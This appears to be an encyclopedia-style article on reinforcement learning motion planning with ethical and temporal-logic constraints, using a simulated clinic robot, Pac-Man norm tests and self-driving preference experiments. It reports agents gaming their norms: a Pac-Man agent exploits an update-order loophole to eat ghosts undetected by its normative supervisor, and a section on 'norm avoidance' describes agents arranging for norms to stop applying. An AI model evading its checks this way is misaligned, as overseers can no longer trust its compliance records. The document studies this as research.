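# Reinforcement learning motion planning under ethical constraints in partially observable environments

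## The planning problem and what the robot can see

Reinforcement learning motion planning under ethical constraints is the study of how a robot or vehicle can learn, by trial and error, where to move while following rules about how it treats people. In a partially observable environment, the machine's sensors miss some of the information needed for a good decision. A hospital robot may be unable to tell which of two similar corridors it is in, and a car's cameras cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. The subject draws on robotics, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, and machine ethics, which studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically.

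Motion planning is older and has no ethical content. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as finding feasible trajectories that take a robot from a starting state to a goal while avoiding obstacles and respecting the system's limits. This is a geometric problem if the map and motors are perfect, but it becomes probabilistic once wheels slip and sensors give wrong readings. *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments for complex tasks* (Li, 2024) observes that research on learned motion planning had seldom dealt with such failures, though they are common in practice.

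### States, actions and rewards

The standard model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is a finite set of states, such as the cells a robot can occupy, and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP assumes that the robot always knows its current state, even if it is unsure where a move will take it.

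A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. In an MDP it can be a simple table with one action for each state. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this sum equals the expected total reward if the process had a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of ending at every step. A discount factor of 0.98 therefore corresponds to a robot whose working life lasts 50 steps on average.

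Someone who knows $T$ and $R$ can compute the best policy without moving the robot at all. Reinforcement learning is for the case where those numbers are unknown. The robot, or more often a simulated copy of it, tries actions, collects rewards and improves its policy from the results. One of the best-known methods is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the algorithm corrects the estimate:

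$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the gap each update closes. Suppose the old estimate is 0, a move gives a reward of −0.1, the best estimate in the new state is 1.0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The fresh estimate is 0.8, and the entry in the table rises from 0 to 0.08. Over many moves, value spreads backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it.

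For a finite MDP, the table converges to the true optimal values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Large problems would need too many table entries, so a neural network estimates the values instead, and convergence is generally no longer guaranteed. Both approaches require the robot to know which state it is in.

### The clinic robot

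Junchao Li, Mingyu Cai and Shaoping Xiao placed their robot in a setting where that assumption fails. It is a small simulated medical clinic, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*. The floor is a four-by-four grid with treatment rooms a, b, c and d, a surgical equipment room, a medical storage room, a central front desk and a charging station. The robot must fetch supplies from the equipment room, deliver them to treatment room a or c, return to the charger, and repeat this cycle indefinitely without ever entering the storage room.

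The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to either side with probability 0.05 each. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. The chance that ten moves all go as intended is about 35%, so a fixed list of moves would soon go wrong. Slips also affect whether the robot follows its rules, because it may slip through an open doorway that it was only meant to pass.

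The robot's sensors point in four fixed directions and detect walls, hallways, doors and windows. Rooms a and d are easier to identify because they have large windows, but several cells in the clinic produce identical readings, so the robot may be unsure of its position even when its sensors work perfectly. Sensor noise can also make its position uncertain. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a 10 by 10 grid for an earlier experiment in *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks in Partially Observable Environments*. In that grid, the robot reads its own cell correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets the reading of a neighbouring cell.

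A waste bin at the end of the clinic's hallway is meant for ordinary rubbish, but patients sometimes throw in used wipes or specimen containers. Xiao and colleagues set the chance that the bin holds biohazardous waste at any given time at 10%, a figure they attribute to historical data from the clinic. When a sensor detects such waste, the clinic's protocol calls for the robot to carry it in a sealed compartment to a secure disposal point near the front desk.

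The model stores facts like these as labels on states. The equipment room always carries its label, while the bin carries the medical waste label with probability 0.1. Xiao and colleagues assume that the robot receives the labels as part of the feedback from its environment. In the clinic, the robot is therefore uncertain mainly about its own position. It can rely on the signal about the bin's contents, which the ethical rule depends on. Assuming such a reliable signal is generous for many other rules.

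### Acting on a belief

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) treats the MDP as a simplification in which each observation reveals the environment's state. Without that simplification, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, a POMDP is a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$, where the first four parts are those of an MDP, $\Omega$ is a finite set of possible observations, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The aim is still to maximise expected discounted reward, and the reward still depends on the true state, although the robot has access only to observations.

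A policy that reacts only to the latest observation takes the same action in every place that looks the same. If the robot should go left in one cell and right in another that looks identical, the policy must be wrong in one of them. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such policies tend to get stuck in loops. Choosing randomly between the two moves helps somewhat, but memory helps far more because the robot usually has a different history when it reaches each cell.

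The most complete way to use memory is to keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible state given everything the robot has observed and done. Write $b(s)$ for the present belief in state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum predicts the probability of $s'$ before the new reading by adding up all the ways the robot could have reached it from the states it might have been in. The factor $O(s', a, o)$ then weights that prediction by how likely the new reading would be if the robot were in $s'$. The denominator is the overall probability of that reading, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

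Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the robot runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. It starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells and moves east. The predicted probabilities are then 0.067 for cell 1, 0.300 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for cell 4. The robot does not see the goal, so the goal's probability becomes zero, and dividing the others by their total of 0.667 gives the second row below. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the same calculation gives the third row.

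| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Two uninformative readings have made cell 4 the likely position, but the belief support, the set of states with a belief above zero, has not shrunk. The robot could still be in any of the three ordinary cells because a move can always fail. For a rule that must hold without exception, the unlikely cells matter as much as the likely one.

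Acting as if the most likely state were the true one is therefore risky, and it also ignores the value of learning more. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Stopping to read a sign takes time and changes the belief, and a good policy stops when the better decisions that follow are worth the delay. The robot updates its beliefs about facts other than position in the same way. Suppose the bin's sensor were fallible, unlike in the clinic, and raised the alarm for 90% of hazardous loads and 10% of harmless ones. If 10% of loads were hazardous, an alarm would raise the belief in a hazard only to 50%.

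If the belief is correct, no other information about the robot's past could improve its decisions. This result depends on knowing $T$ and $O$, because an error in either makes the belief wrong. Using the belief also turns a POMDP into an MDP whose states are probability distributions. There are infinitely many of these, and finding an exact solution often takes too much computation. The clinic robot doesn't need to know $T$ or $O$ because it uses an approach Li calls model-free, in which it learns to choose actions directly from a record of recent observations.

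### When a limit is ethical

Many limits that planners follow have nothing to do with ethics. For example, a robot must not drive into a wall, and a distance sensor is enough to check that it does not. The ban on the clinic's storage room is similar, since the robot's position alone determines whether it has complied. The waste rule is different because it protects patients and staff, who have a claim not to come into contact with infectious material. Obeying it can take the robot away from a delivery that a doctor is waiting for. A range finder also cannot detect what is inside the bin, however precisely it measures the outside.

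These marks do not sharply separate ethical rules from safety rules. Avoiding a collision is a duty when the obstacle is a person, and a driver's duty of care extends to someone who may or may not be behind the van. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research on training agents to behave ethically and found that many of the test problems were grid worlds with forbidden areas. In many cases, they found it hard to see what distinguished the problems from ordinary safe reinforcement learning. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to part of the clinic. Ethical rules and safety rules take a similar formal shape in a planner. They differ in whom they protect and why, which people have to decide before training begins. Xiao and colleagues likewise place responsibility for a system's behaviour with the humans who design, develop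 and deploy it.

Once there is a rule, its designers must decide how much weight it carries against the task. A hard limit may not be broken for any amount of task reward. A soft limit either attaches a penalty to violations, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, or allows a set amount of violation. The clinic example includes both versions of the waste rule. Under the hard version, the robot must deal with the waste before anything else, and under the soft version, it receives a small penalty for delay. Choosing between them is a moral judgement about the case, and uncertainty complicates it, since little can be guaranteed about any single move when the robot slips sideways one time in ten.

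### Where the subject came from

Many early machine ethics systems reasoned from rules that programmers had written in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) objected that such systems cannot reason about conditions missing from their rules. They proposed a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the true ethical utility function, so the agent has to learn from people what is right. In the clinic, the designers supply the ethical rule, and the robot is uncertain about the world instead.

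Later work mostly used other approaches. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gave an agent separate individual and ethical objectives. A review by Vishwanath and colleagues, which covers publications up to the start of 2024, lists thirteen papers that use several objectives in this way and only two that use POMDPs.

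Meanwhile, roboticists were using temporal logic to give robots tasks more complex than reaching a single goal. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements such as "always avoid this room" and "eventually reach the charger". They applied it first to MDPs and then to POMDPs. According to Li and colleagues, many of the POMDP methods required known probabilities. Their 2023 method learns without them. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) had already addressed unknown probabilities for safety constraints that change over time.

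Li, Cai and Xiao brought the two lines together in work published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) had already covered planning with norms under uncertainty, in cases where norms clash and actions have uncertain outcomes. Li, Cai and Xiao's contribution was to combine hard and soft ethical limits with a temporal-logic task, for a robot that cannot determine its position with certainty and has to learn the effects of its moves from experience.

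## Writing an ethical rule in a form a planner can use

The ethical rule in Li, Cai and Xiao's clinic starts as a plain-language instruction to dispose of hazardous waste at once. A planner needs a more precise version, one that lets a program determine from a record of the robot's movements whether the robot obeyed. To write it, the designers have to decide which facts the rule mentions, who supplies them, when the rule applies, what counts as a breach, and what the robot must do after one.

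### From a sentence to a test

Xiao and colleagues build the rule from two labels. "Waste" is true when the bin holds biohazardous material, and "FD" is true when the robot reaches the disposal point at the front desk. A sensor supplies the first label and the robot's position determines the second.

Someone still has to decide what the sensor should treat as hazardous. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) calls such a decision a constitutive norm, which has the form "in context C, A counts as B". For example, opening a certain file may count as violating a patient's privacy. Without such a norm, a ban on violating privacy would never apply to anything, because no instrument detects privacy directly. In the clinic, the corresponding norm is that a used specimen container counts as medical waste.

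With the labels in place, Xiao and colleagues write the rule as

$$\varphi_{\text{norm}} = \Box(\text{Waste} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{FD}).$$

This formula is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), where $\Box$ means "always" and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". It means that whenever the bin holds hazardous waste, the robot must be at the front desk one step later.

Read literally, the formula is stricter than the English sentence. The robot moves one cell at a time, so it can comply only if it is already at the desk or beside it, and even from a neighbouring cell one move in ten doesn't go where intended. Xiao and colleagues describe more lenient behaviour, in which the robot detects the waste on its way to treatment room c, diverts to the desk, and then resumes the delivery. This takes several moves. The formula matches this description only if "next" refers to the next labelled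 place the robot visits. Otherwise, a formula with "until" would fit better, one that forbids deliveries and charging until the robot has reached the desk.

The formula also doesn't require the robot to carry the waste. All four of the robot's actions are moves, so it would satisfy the formula even if it arrived at the desk with an empty compartment. The model has to specify that the robot collects the waste when it passes the bin.

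"At once" matters because it sets a deadline. Neufeld distinguishes obligations that hold at every moment while some condition lasts, such as wearing a helmet while cycling, from obligations to get something done, such as going shopping when your spouse asks. Disposal is the second kind. If the rule only required the robot to reach the desk eventually, the robot would never have definitely failed at any point, because it could still go later.

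### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, has a compact notation for these choices. In Neufeld's version, $O(A \mid B)$ means that $A$ is obligatory when $B$ is true. An agent breaches this obligation whenever $B$ is true and $A$ is not. A prohibition is an obligation to avoid something, so $F(A \mid B)$ is shorthand for $O(\neg A \mid B)$. The ban on the clinic's storage room is an unconditional prohibition.

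Permission can be weak or strong. An agent has weak permission to do something if no norm forbids it. For instance, the clinic robot may pass through treatment room b because no rule covers that room. A strong permission explicitly states that the agent may do something, often as an exception to a prohibition or an obligation. For example, a clinic that bans the robot from the storage room might allow it in during a fire.

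An agent can't breach a permission of either kind. For example, a robot that is permitted to enter the storage room during a fire does nothing wrong by staying outside.

### Testing the clinic's mapping

Li, Cai and Xiao use these categories to sort norms into hard and soft limits. Obligations and prohibitions, including conditional ones, become hard limits written in LTL. Permissions, both weak and strong, become soft limits, which designers express through the reward. Xiao and colleagues associate hard limits with deontology, which judges actions by duties, and soft limits with utilitarianism, which judges them by outcomes.

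The treatment of obligations and prohibitions follows naturally from the definitions, but the treatment of permissions does not. In the soft version of the waste rule, the robot loses 0.01 for each move it makes between detecting the waste and delivering it to the desk. The penalty for an ordinary move is 0.1, so ten moves of delay add about the same penalty as one extra move. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the robot recharges its battery before dealing with the waste. If the robot had permission to postpone disposal, there would be no penalty for the delay. A small penalty expresses a mild preference for prompt disposal, or an obligation with very little weight.

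The mismatch is greater for strong permissions, which Xiao and colleagues describe as possible exceptions that override obligations and prohibitions. Suppose the clinic lets the robot postpone disposal when a patient urgently needs supplies. The exception cancels the duty during the emergency and leaves it in full force otherwise. The penalty still applies when the robot delays during the emergency, and it is small enough that the robot can delay at other times with little loss of reward.

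An exception belongs in the condition of the hard rule:

$$\Box\big((\text{Waste} \land \neg\text{Urgent}) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{FD}\big).$$

This version needs a new label, "Urgent", and a person or sensor to supply it. Weak permissions need no encoding, because the planner already treats as available anything that no rule forbids.

A clinic may still want the soft version, since prompt disposal should sometimes give way to other work. But calling it a permission is misleading. A manager who approved a "permission to postpone" would expect delay to be blameless, whereas the reward function penalizes it as a minor fault, which the robot commits whenever the alternative would reduce its reward more.

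### Where LTL falls short

LTL can handle exceptions if someone writes them into the conditions, as in the formula with "Urgent". Conflicts between norms can be handled the same way. In Neufeld's example, a driver must not speed but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. Limiting the ban to ordinary journeys removes the conflict. As the number of norms grows, however, each new exception may require changes to several existing formulas.

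Neufeld offers an algorithm that automates this work. It goes through every combination of labels, uses a deontic logic to check whether a state with those labels would breach the norms, and forbids the combinations that would. Suppose that electricity should be saved when a room is empty, and that having the lights off counts as saving it. The labels "on" and "empty" have four combinations, and only the one with both labels true is a breach, so the result is "never on and empty". The number of combinations doubles with each added label. The clinic's formulas use seven labels, which makes 128 combinations, but thirty labels would make more than a billion. The finished formula also leaves out the aim of saving electricity, so a reader can't see why the restriction exists.

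Guido Governatori showed in 2015 that the obvious LTL translation of "p is obligatory", which is "p is always true", gives wrong answers. For example, it turns "A is permitted" into "A will eventually happen", because in LTL "not always not A" is equivalent to "eventually A".

Neufeld proves that no other translation would succeed if at least one obligation can be obeyed. Suppose a formula $X$ represents "p is obligatory" and is true of exactly those runs that comply with it. Its negation $\neg X$ should then represent "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can breach a permission, so every run complies with it and $\neg X$ is true of every run. Any run that obeys the obligation therefore makes both $X$ and $\neg X$ true, which is a contradiction.

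Defenders of LTL can avoid this result by using the formula only to describe the runs that comply with the norm, not to represent the norm itself. Neufeld accepts this use, and it is all the clinic's planner needs. The remaining difficulty is what happens after a breach.

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when an agent has breached another obligation. The best-known example is that you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a more practical example, in which an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, it ought to place an order.

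The clinic robot could easily need such a rule. If it drives past the open door of the storage room, it has a 0.05 probability of slipping inside. If it does, the formula "never enter the storage room" is false for the whole run, whether the robot leaves immediately or spends an hour among the shelves. The clinic would presumably want it to leave and report to the front desk.

Neufeld works through a full example with a simulated merchant who crosses a forest to reach a market, earning rewards for collecting wood and ore. Bandits attack in certain areas. The merchant has two norms:

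1. Do not enter a dangerous area.
2. If you are in a dangerous area, negotiate, which means handing over your goods.

The merchant cannot avoid a breach, because every route out of the home region crosses a dangerous area. Further on, the merchant can choose between another dangerous area and a safe route. The sensible plan is to cross the first area, hand over the goods there, and then take the safe route.

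One way to write the norms in LTL is to require full compliance, which gives "never be in danger". The merchant then can't leave home, and the duty to negotiate never applies. The other way is to accept any run in which the merchant negotiates whenever it is in danger. The ban on dangerous areas then has no effect, and the most profitable path goes through both dangerous areas.

Neither formula produces the sensible plan, because an LTL formula only divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The merchant needs a ranking in which avoiding danger is best, entering and negotiating is worse, and entering without negotiating is worst. This objection doesn't apply to contrary-to-duty obligations where a payment fully makes up for a breach, as in some legal rules, because either compliance or compensation is then acceptable. Neufeld also allows that a set of formulas covering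 both ideal and less than ideal behaviour might solve the problem, but knew of no such method for reinforcement learning in 2023.

### Checking norms at every step

Neufeld's own solution keeps the norms as explicit rules, which a reasoner applies while the agent runs. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. To show that something is obligatory, the reasoner finds a rule that supports it and examines every rule that supports the opposite. Each opposing rule must either fail to apply or lose to a rule with higher priority. For the driver with the dying child, both the ban on speeding and the duty to speed apply, and the duty wins because it has higher priority. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of facts and rules.

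The component that does this reasoning is called a normative supervisor. At each step, it translates the current state into facts, combines them with the norms, and removes the actions that would cause a breach. The agent then chooses from what is left:

$$\pi_N(s) \in \arg\max_{a \in A_N(s)} Q(s,a),$$

where $A_N(s)$ is the set of actions that survive the check in state $s$. If every action would breach some norm, $A_N(s)$ contains the least bad ones, which in one version of the supervisor are those with the fewest breaches. This fallback supplies the ranking that the merchant needed. Once the merchant is in a dangerous area, any response other than negotiating adds a further breach. In Neufeld's test, the merchant crossed the unavoidable area, gave up its goods and then took the safe route.

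Most of the tests used the video game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts pursue it. A special pellet makes the ghosts temporarily edible, and eating one earns 200 points. The agent had learned to eat ghosts, and Neufeld imposed a "vegan" norm that forbids it. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

| Maze | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
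|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (20 × 11) | Off | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Large (20 × 11) | On | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Small (5 × 3) | Off | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Small (5 × 3) | On | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |

In the large maze, the supervisor almost eliminated ghost-eating without affecting how often Pac-Man won, and most of the lost score was the missing points for ghosts. The supervisor records each breach, and according to its records, Pac-Man had eaten ghosts only when trapped. Neufeld also added a contrary-to-duty rule that Pac-Man must stand still if it does eat a ghost, and applied it to one of these recorded situations. The supervisor had previously rated all the available moves as equally bad, but with the new rule it recommended standing still. This demonstrates the mechanism in a single state but does not measure its reliability.

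In the small maze, the agent kept heading for situations in which its preferred action was unavailable, because the supervisor checks only the next move and the agent had learned its policy without any restrictions. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road and has to turn back at the entrance. If the street leading to the entrance is one-way, the car has no legal option left.

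Running the supervisor during training as well raised the share of games won in the small maze to 80.5%, but Pac-Man still ate an average of 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor recorded no breaches. The agent had found a loophole in the order of the game's updates. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the special pellet's cell at the same moment, the game makes the ghost edible after the move but before deciding who eats whom. The ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move, so the supervisor allowed it. Neufeld closed the loophole by forbidding Pac-Man from entering the cell. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games.

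Another option is to penalize the agent during training whenever the supervisor detects a breach. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes this approach and notes that it may fail to capture some conflicts between norms and some contrary-to-duty obligations.

The reasoner is probably fast enough for a slow-moving robot. In the vegan tests, it took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. Missing information is a more serious problem. The supervisor received the true positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whereas the clinic robot may be unable to tell which of two identical cells it is in. If a left turn leads into the storage room from only one of them, the supervisor can't determine whether to remove the left turn.

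Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, extends the supervisor to cases where people disagree about which norms apply. The learning agent is Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and a set of advisors serves as Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. The advisors represent stakeholders, who in an earlier system that Alcaraz builds on include the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. They present arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can reinstate the norm by defeating that argument. Because these arguments are hard to write by hand, Alcaraz also provides an algorithm that extracts them automatically.

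Alcaraz also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms, for example by creating the conditions under which a norm stops applying. Pac-Man's loophole is similar. If the clinic allowed its robot to postpone disposal when the battery was low, the robot might learn to approach the bin with a low battery. Each exception that makes a rule more humane can create such a loophole. Alcaraz proposes and tests ways to reduce the problem but leaves formal guarantees for the pipeline to future work.

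### Where the rule comes from

A supervisor can only apply norms that somebody has supplied. In the clinic, they come from an existing hygiene protocol. *A Multi-Objective Optimization Strategy Based on the IEEE Std 7000-2021 Ethical Standard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) translates the ethical principles of a published engineering standard into objectives for a rescue robot's trajectory planner. Because the standard is public, outsiders can look up where a principle came from. The translation still requires judgement, and making a principle one objective among several implies that other objectives may outweigh it.

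Another approach is to ask people which behaviour they prefer instead of writing a rule. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this for self-driving cars. Their system is meant to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 collision scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers that includes the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each possible path.

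Two college-level raters with no formal training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A reward model learned to give each outcome a score $R$ that reproduced their choices, on the assumption that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

A rater is equally likely to choose either option when their scores are equal, and prefers $A$ about 73% of the time when it scores one point higher. The driving agent then trained on a reward that weighted these learned scores at 0.7 and hand-written safety terms at 0.3.

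Mbrice and colleagues compared the agent's choices with a utilitarian rule under which the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. The agent agreed with the rule in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of the full set of 200 scenarios and an agent that always did so would have scored 50% on that set. When they removed the preferences and trained the agent directly on the hand-written reward, accuracy reached 90.3%. This was the peak of a training curve, so it is not directly comparable with the test score, although the gap is large. They also trained an agent on a Kantian rule under which staying on course was always correct. The agent learned to stay on course, which shows only that the training procedure worked.

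Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. They connect the result to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by failing to act. The experiment shows that training on preferences can make a planner depart from a written rule. But with only two raters, it can't establish what people generally prefer or separate a widespread bias from one person's habits, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. The test set is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 17 out of 40 is wide, from about 29% to 58%.

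As training continued, the learned reward levelled off while performance on the utilitarian rule kept falling. Mbrice and colleagues describe this as overfitting to noise in the preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent learned the raters' morality faithfully. An agent that never swerves left may have a faulty reward model and no coherent moral preference. The scenarios were also easier than real driving because the agent received the exact number of pedestrians in each path, whereas a car whose view is blocked by a parked van would have to estimate it.

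## Hard limits: tracking the rule with an automaton

A temporal formula describes a whole run of the robot, and in the clinic a run never ends. The planner has to choose moves partway through, so it needs a record of how far the robot has got with its task and whether it has broken a rule. An automaton can keep that record. It has a finite number of states and moves between them according to the labels the robot receives. Li, Cai and Xiao enforce their hard limits by attaching an automaton to the planning model. Xiao and colleagues describe compliance under this method as guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only the detection of breaches, not the policy that the robot learns.

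### Always, eventually, next and until

Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks*, evaluate LTL formulas over an infinite sequence of label sets, one set for each time step. Two temporal operators are basic. The formula $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next") is true now if $\varphi$ is true at the next step. The formula $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2$ ("until") is true now if $\varphi_2$ is true at some present or future step and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before that. "Eventually" and "always" follow from "until":

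$$\Diamond\varphi \equiv \text{True}\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi, \qquad \Box\varphi \equiv \neg\Diamond\neg\varphi.$$

The combination $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ still lies ahead at every step, so it comes true infinitely often. Robots with a repeating job need this combination. Xiao and colleagues write the clinic's task as

$$\varphi_{\text{task}} = \Box\Diamond\big(\text{Equip} \land \Diamond((a \lor c) \land \Diamond\,\text{Chrg})\big) \land \Box\neg S.$$

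"Equip", "a", "c", "Chrg" and "S" are true when the robot is in the equipment room, treatment room a, treatment room c, the charging station and the storage room, respectively. The first part requires the robot to repeatedly visit the equipment room, then a treatment room, then the charger. The second part bans the storage room.

The nesting seems to fix the order of the visits, but over an endless run it doesn't. Any run that visits all three kinds of place infinitely often satisfies the first part, because every visit to the equipment room has a later delivery and a still later recharge somewhere ahead of it. A robot that forever went from the equipment room to the charger and only then to a patient would comply. Li and colleagues fixed the order for one round of a similar job in a virtual office by using "until":

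$$(\neg(a \lor c)\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{Print}) \land (\neg\text{Sply}\ \mathcal{U}\ (a \lor c)) \land \Diamond\,\text{Sply} \land \Box\neg S.$$

Here the robot may not enter office a or c until it has visited the printer room, and may not go to the supply station until it has visited one of those offices.

### Turning a formula into an automaton

The storage ban $\Box\neg S$ needs only two automaton states, "clear" and "breached". The automaton starts in "clear" and stays there as long as the robot receives no S label. The first S label moves it to "breached", which is a sink, or trap, meaning a state that no label can move it out of.

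The waste rule $\Box(\text{Waste} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{FD})$ needs a third state, because the automaton must remember for one step that a duty is due.

| Current state | Labels after the move | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | No Waste | Idle |
| Idle | Waste | Due |
| Due | FD without Waste | Idle |
| Due | FD and Waste | Due |
| Due | No FD | Breached |
| Breached | Any | Breached |

An ordinary automaton accepts or rejects its input when the input ends. A Büchi automaton reads endless input and accepts a run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. In the storage automaton, "clear" is the accepting state, so the automaton accepts exactly those runs that never leave that state. A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets, and a run must return to each of them infinitely often. The clinic's task fits this form, with one set each for the equipment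 room, the treatment rooms and the charger.

Some formulas also require a guess about the future. Suppose a robot must eventually reach the charger and stay there forever, which is $\Diamond\Box\,\text{Chrg}$. When it arrives, the labels so far don't determine whether it will leave again, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can express the requirement. A limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton (LDGBA) can, by using a jump that consumes no label and represents the guess that the robot will now stay. After the jump, every label leads to exactly one next state, and leaving the charger leads to the trap. All accepting states lie in this deterministic part. The planner treats the jump as an additional action.

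Li and colleagues demonstrated the jump on a 10 by 10 grid. The robot had to visit either places labelled *a* or places labelled *b* infinitely often, while avoiding traps labelled *c*. One jump committed it to *a* and another to *b*. Li and colleagues triggered one of these jumps at random in each episode, and the neural network learned only the ordinary moves. This procedure would have committed the robot to *b* in some episodes even if the robot could not reach any place labelled *b*.

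Earlier planners often used deterministic Rabin automata, which also specify states that a run may visit only finitely often. According to Li and colleagues, the limit-deterministic form can have fewer states, and several accepting sets give the robot more frequent rewards than one does. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) cites a 2022 result by Hahn and colleagues showing that Rabin automata are unsuitable for model-free learning of such objectives. Algorithms that build a model of the environment can still use Rabin automata.

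### The product model

Li and colleagues join the automaton to the POMDP by pairing every state $s$ of the environment with every automaton state $q$. The clinic's 16 cells and the two states of the storage automaton make 32 pairs. When the robot moves, $s$ changes by chance as before, and $q$ changes according to the labels of the new cell. If labels can also be random, the probability of a combined move is

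$$T^{\times}(\langle s,q\rangle, a, \langle s',q'\rangle) = T(s,a,s') \sum_{l:\ \delta(q,l)=q'} P_L(s',l),$$

where $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function and $P_L(s',l)$ is the probability that cell $s'$ carries the labels $l$. Suppose the robot heads for the bin from a neighbouring cell with no duty pending. It arrives with probability 0.9 and finds hazardous waste with probability 0.1, so it enters the pair ⟨bin, due⟩ with probability 0.09 and ⟨bin, idle⟩ with probability 0.81. The published definition omits the factor $P_L$, which makes the probabilities add up to more than one when a label is random. A simulator that draws the labels at random supplies the factor anyway.

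The sensors give readings about $s$ only. The robot can still know $q$ for certain, because $q$ depends only on labels and Li and colleagues assume that the robot receives every label correctly. Correct labels also help the robot work out its position. In their virtual office, whose layout resembles the clinic's, rooms b and c produce identical sensor readings, but a robot that receives the label c knows which room it is in.

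The policy uses a recurrent network to select each action based on recent observations and automaton states. If the robot doesn't know the formula, it can't compute the automaton state $q$, so the network receives recent labels instead. Xiao and colleagues assume that the clinic robot doesn't know the formula and has to learn its task from the rewards.

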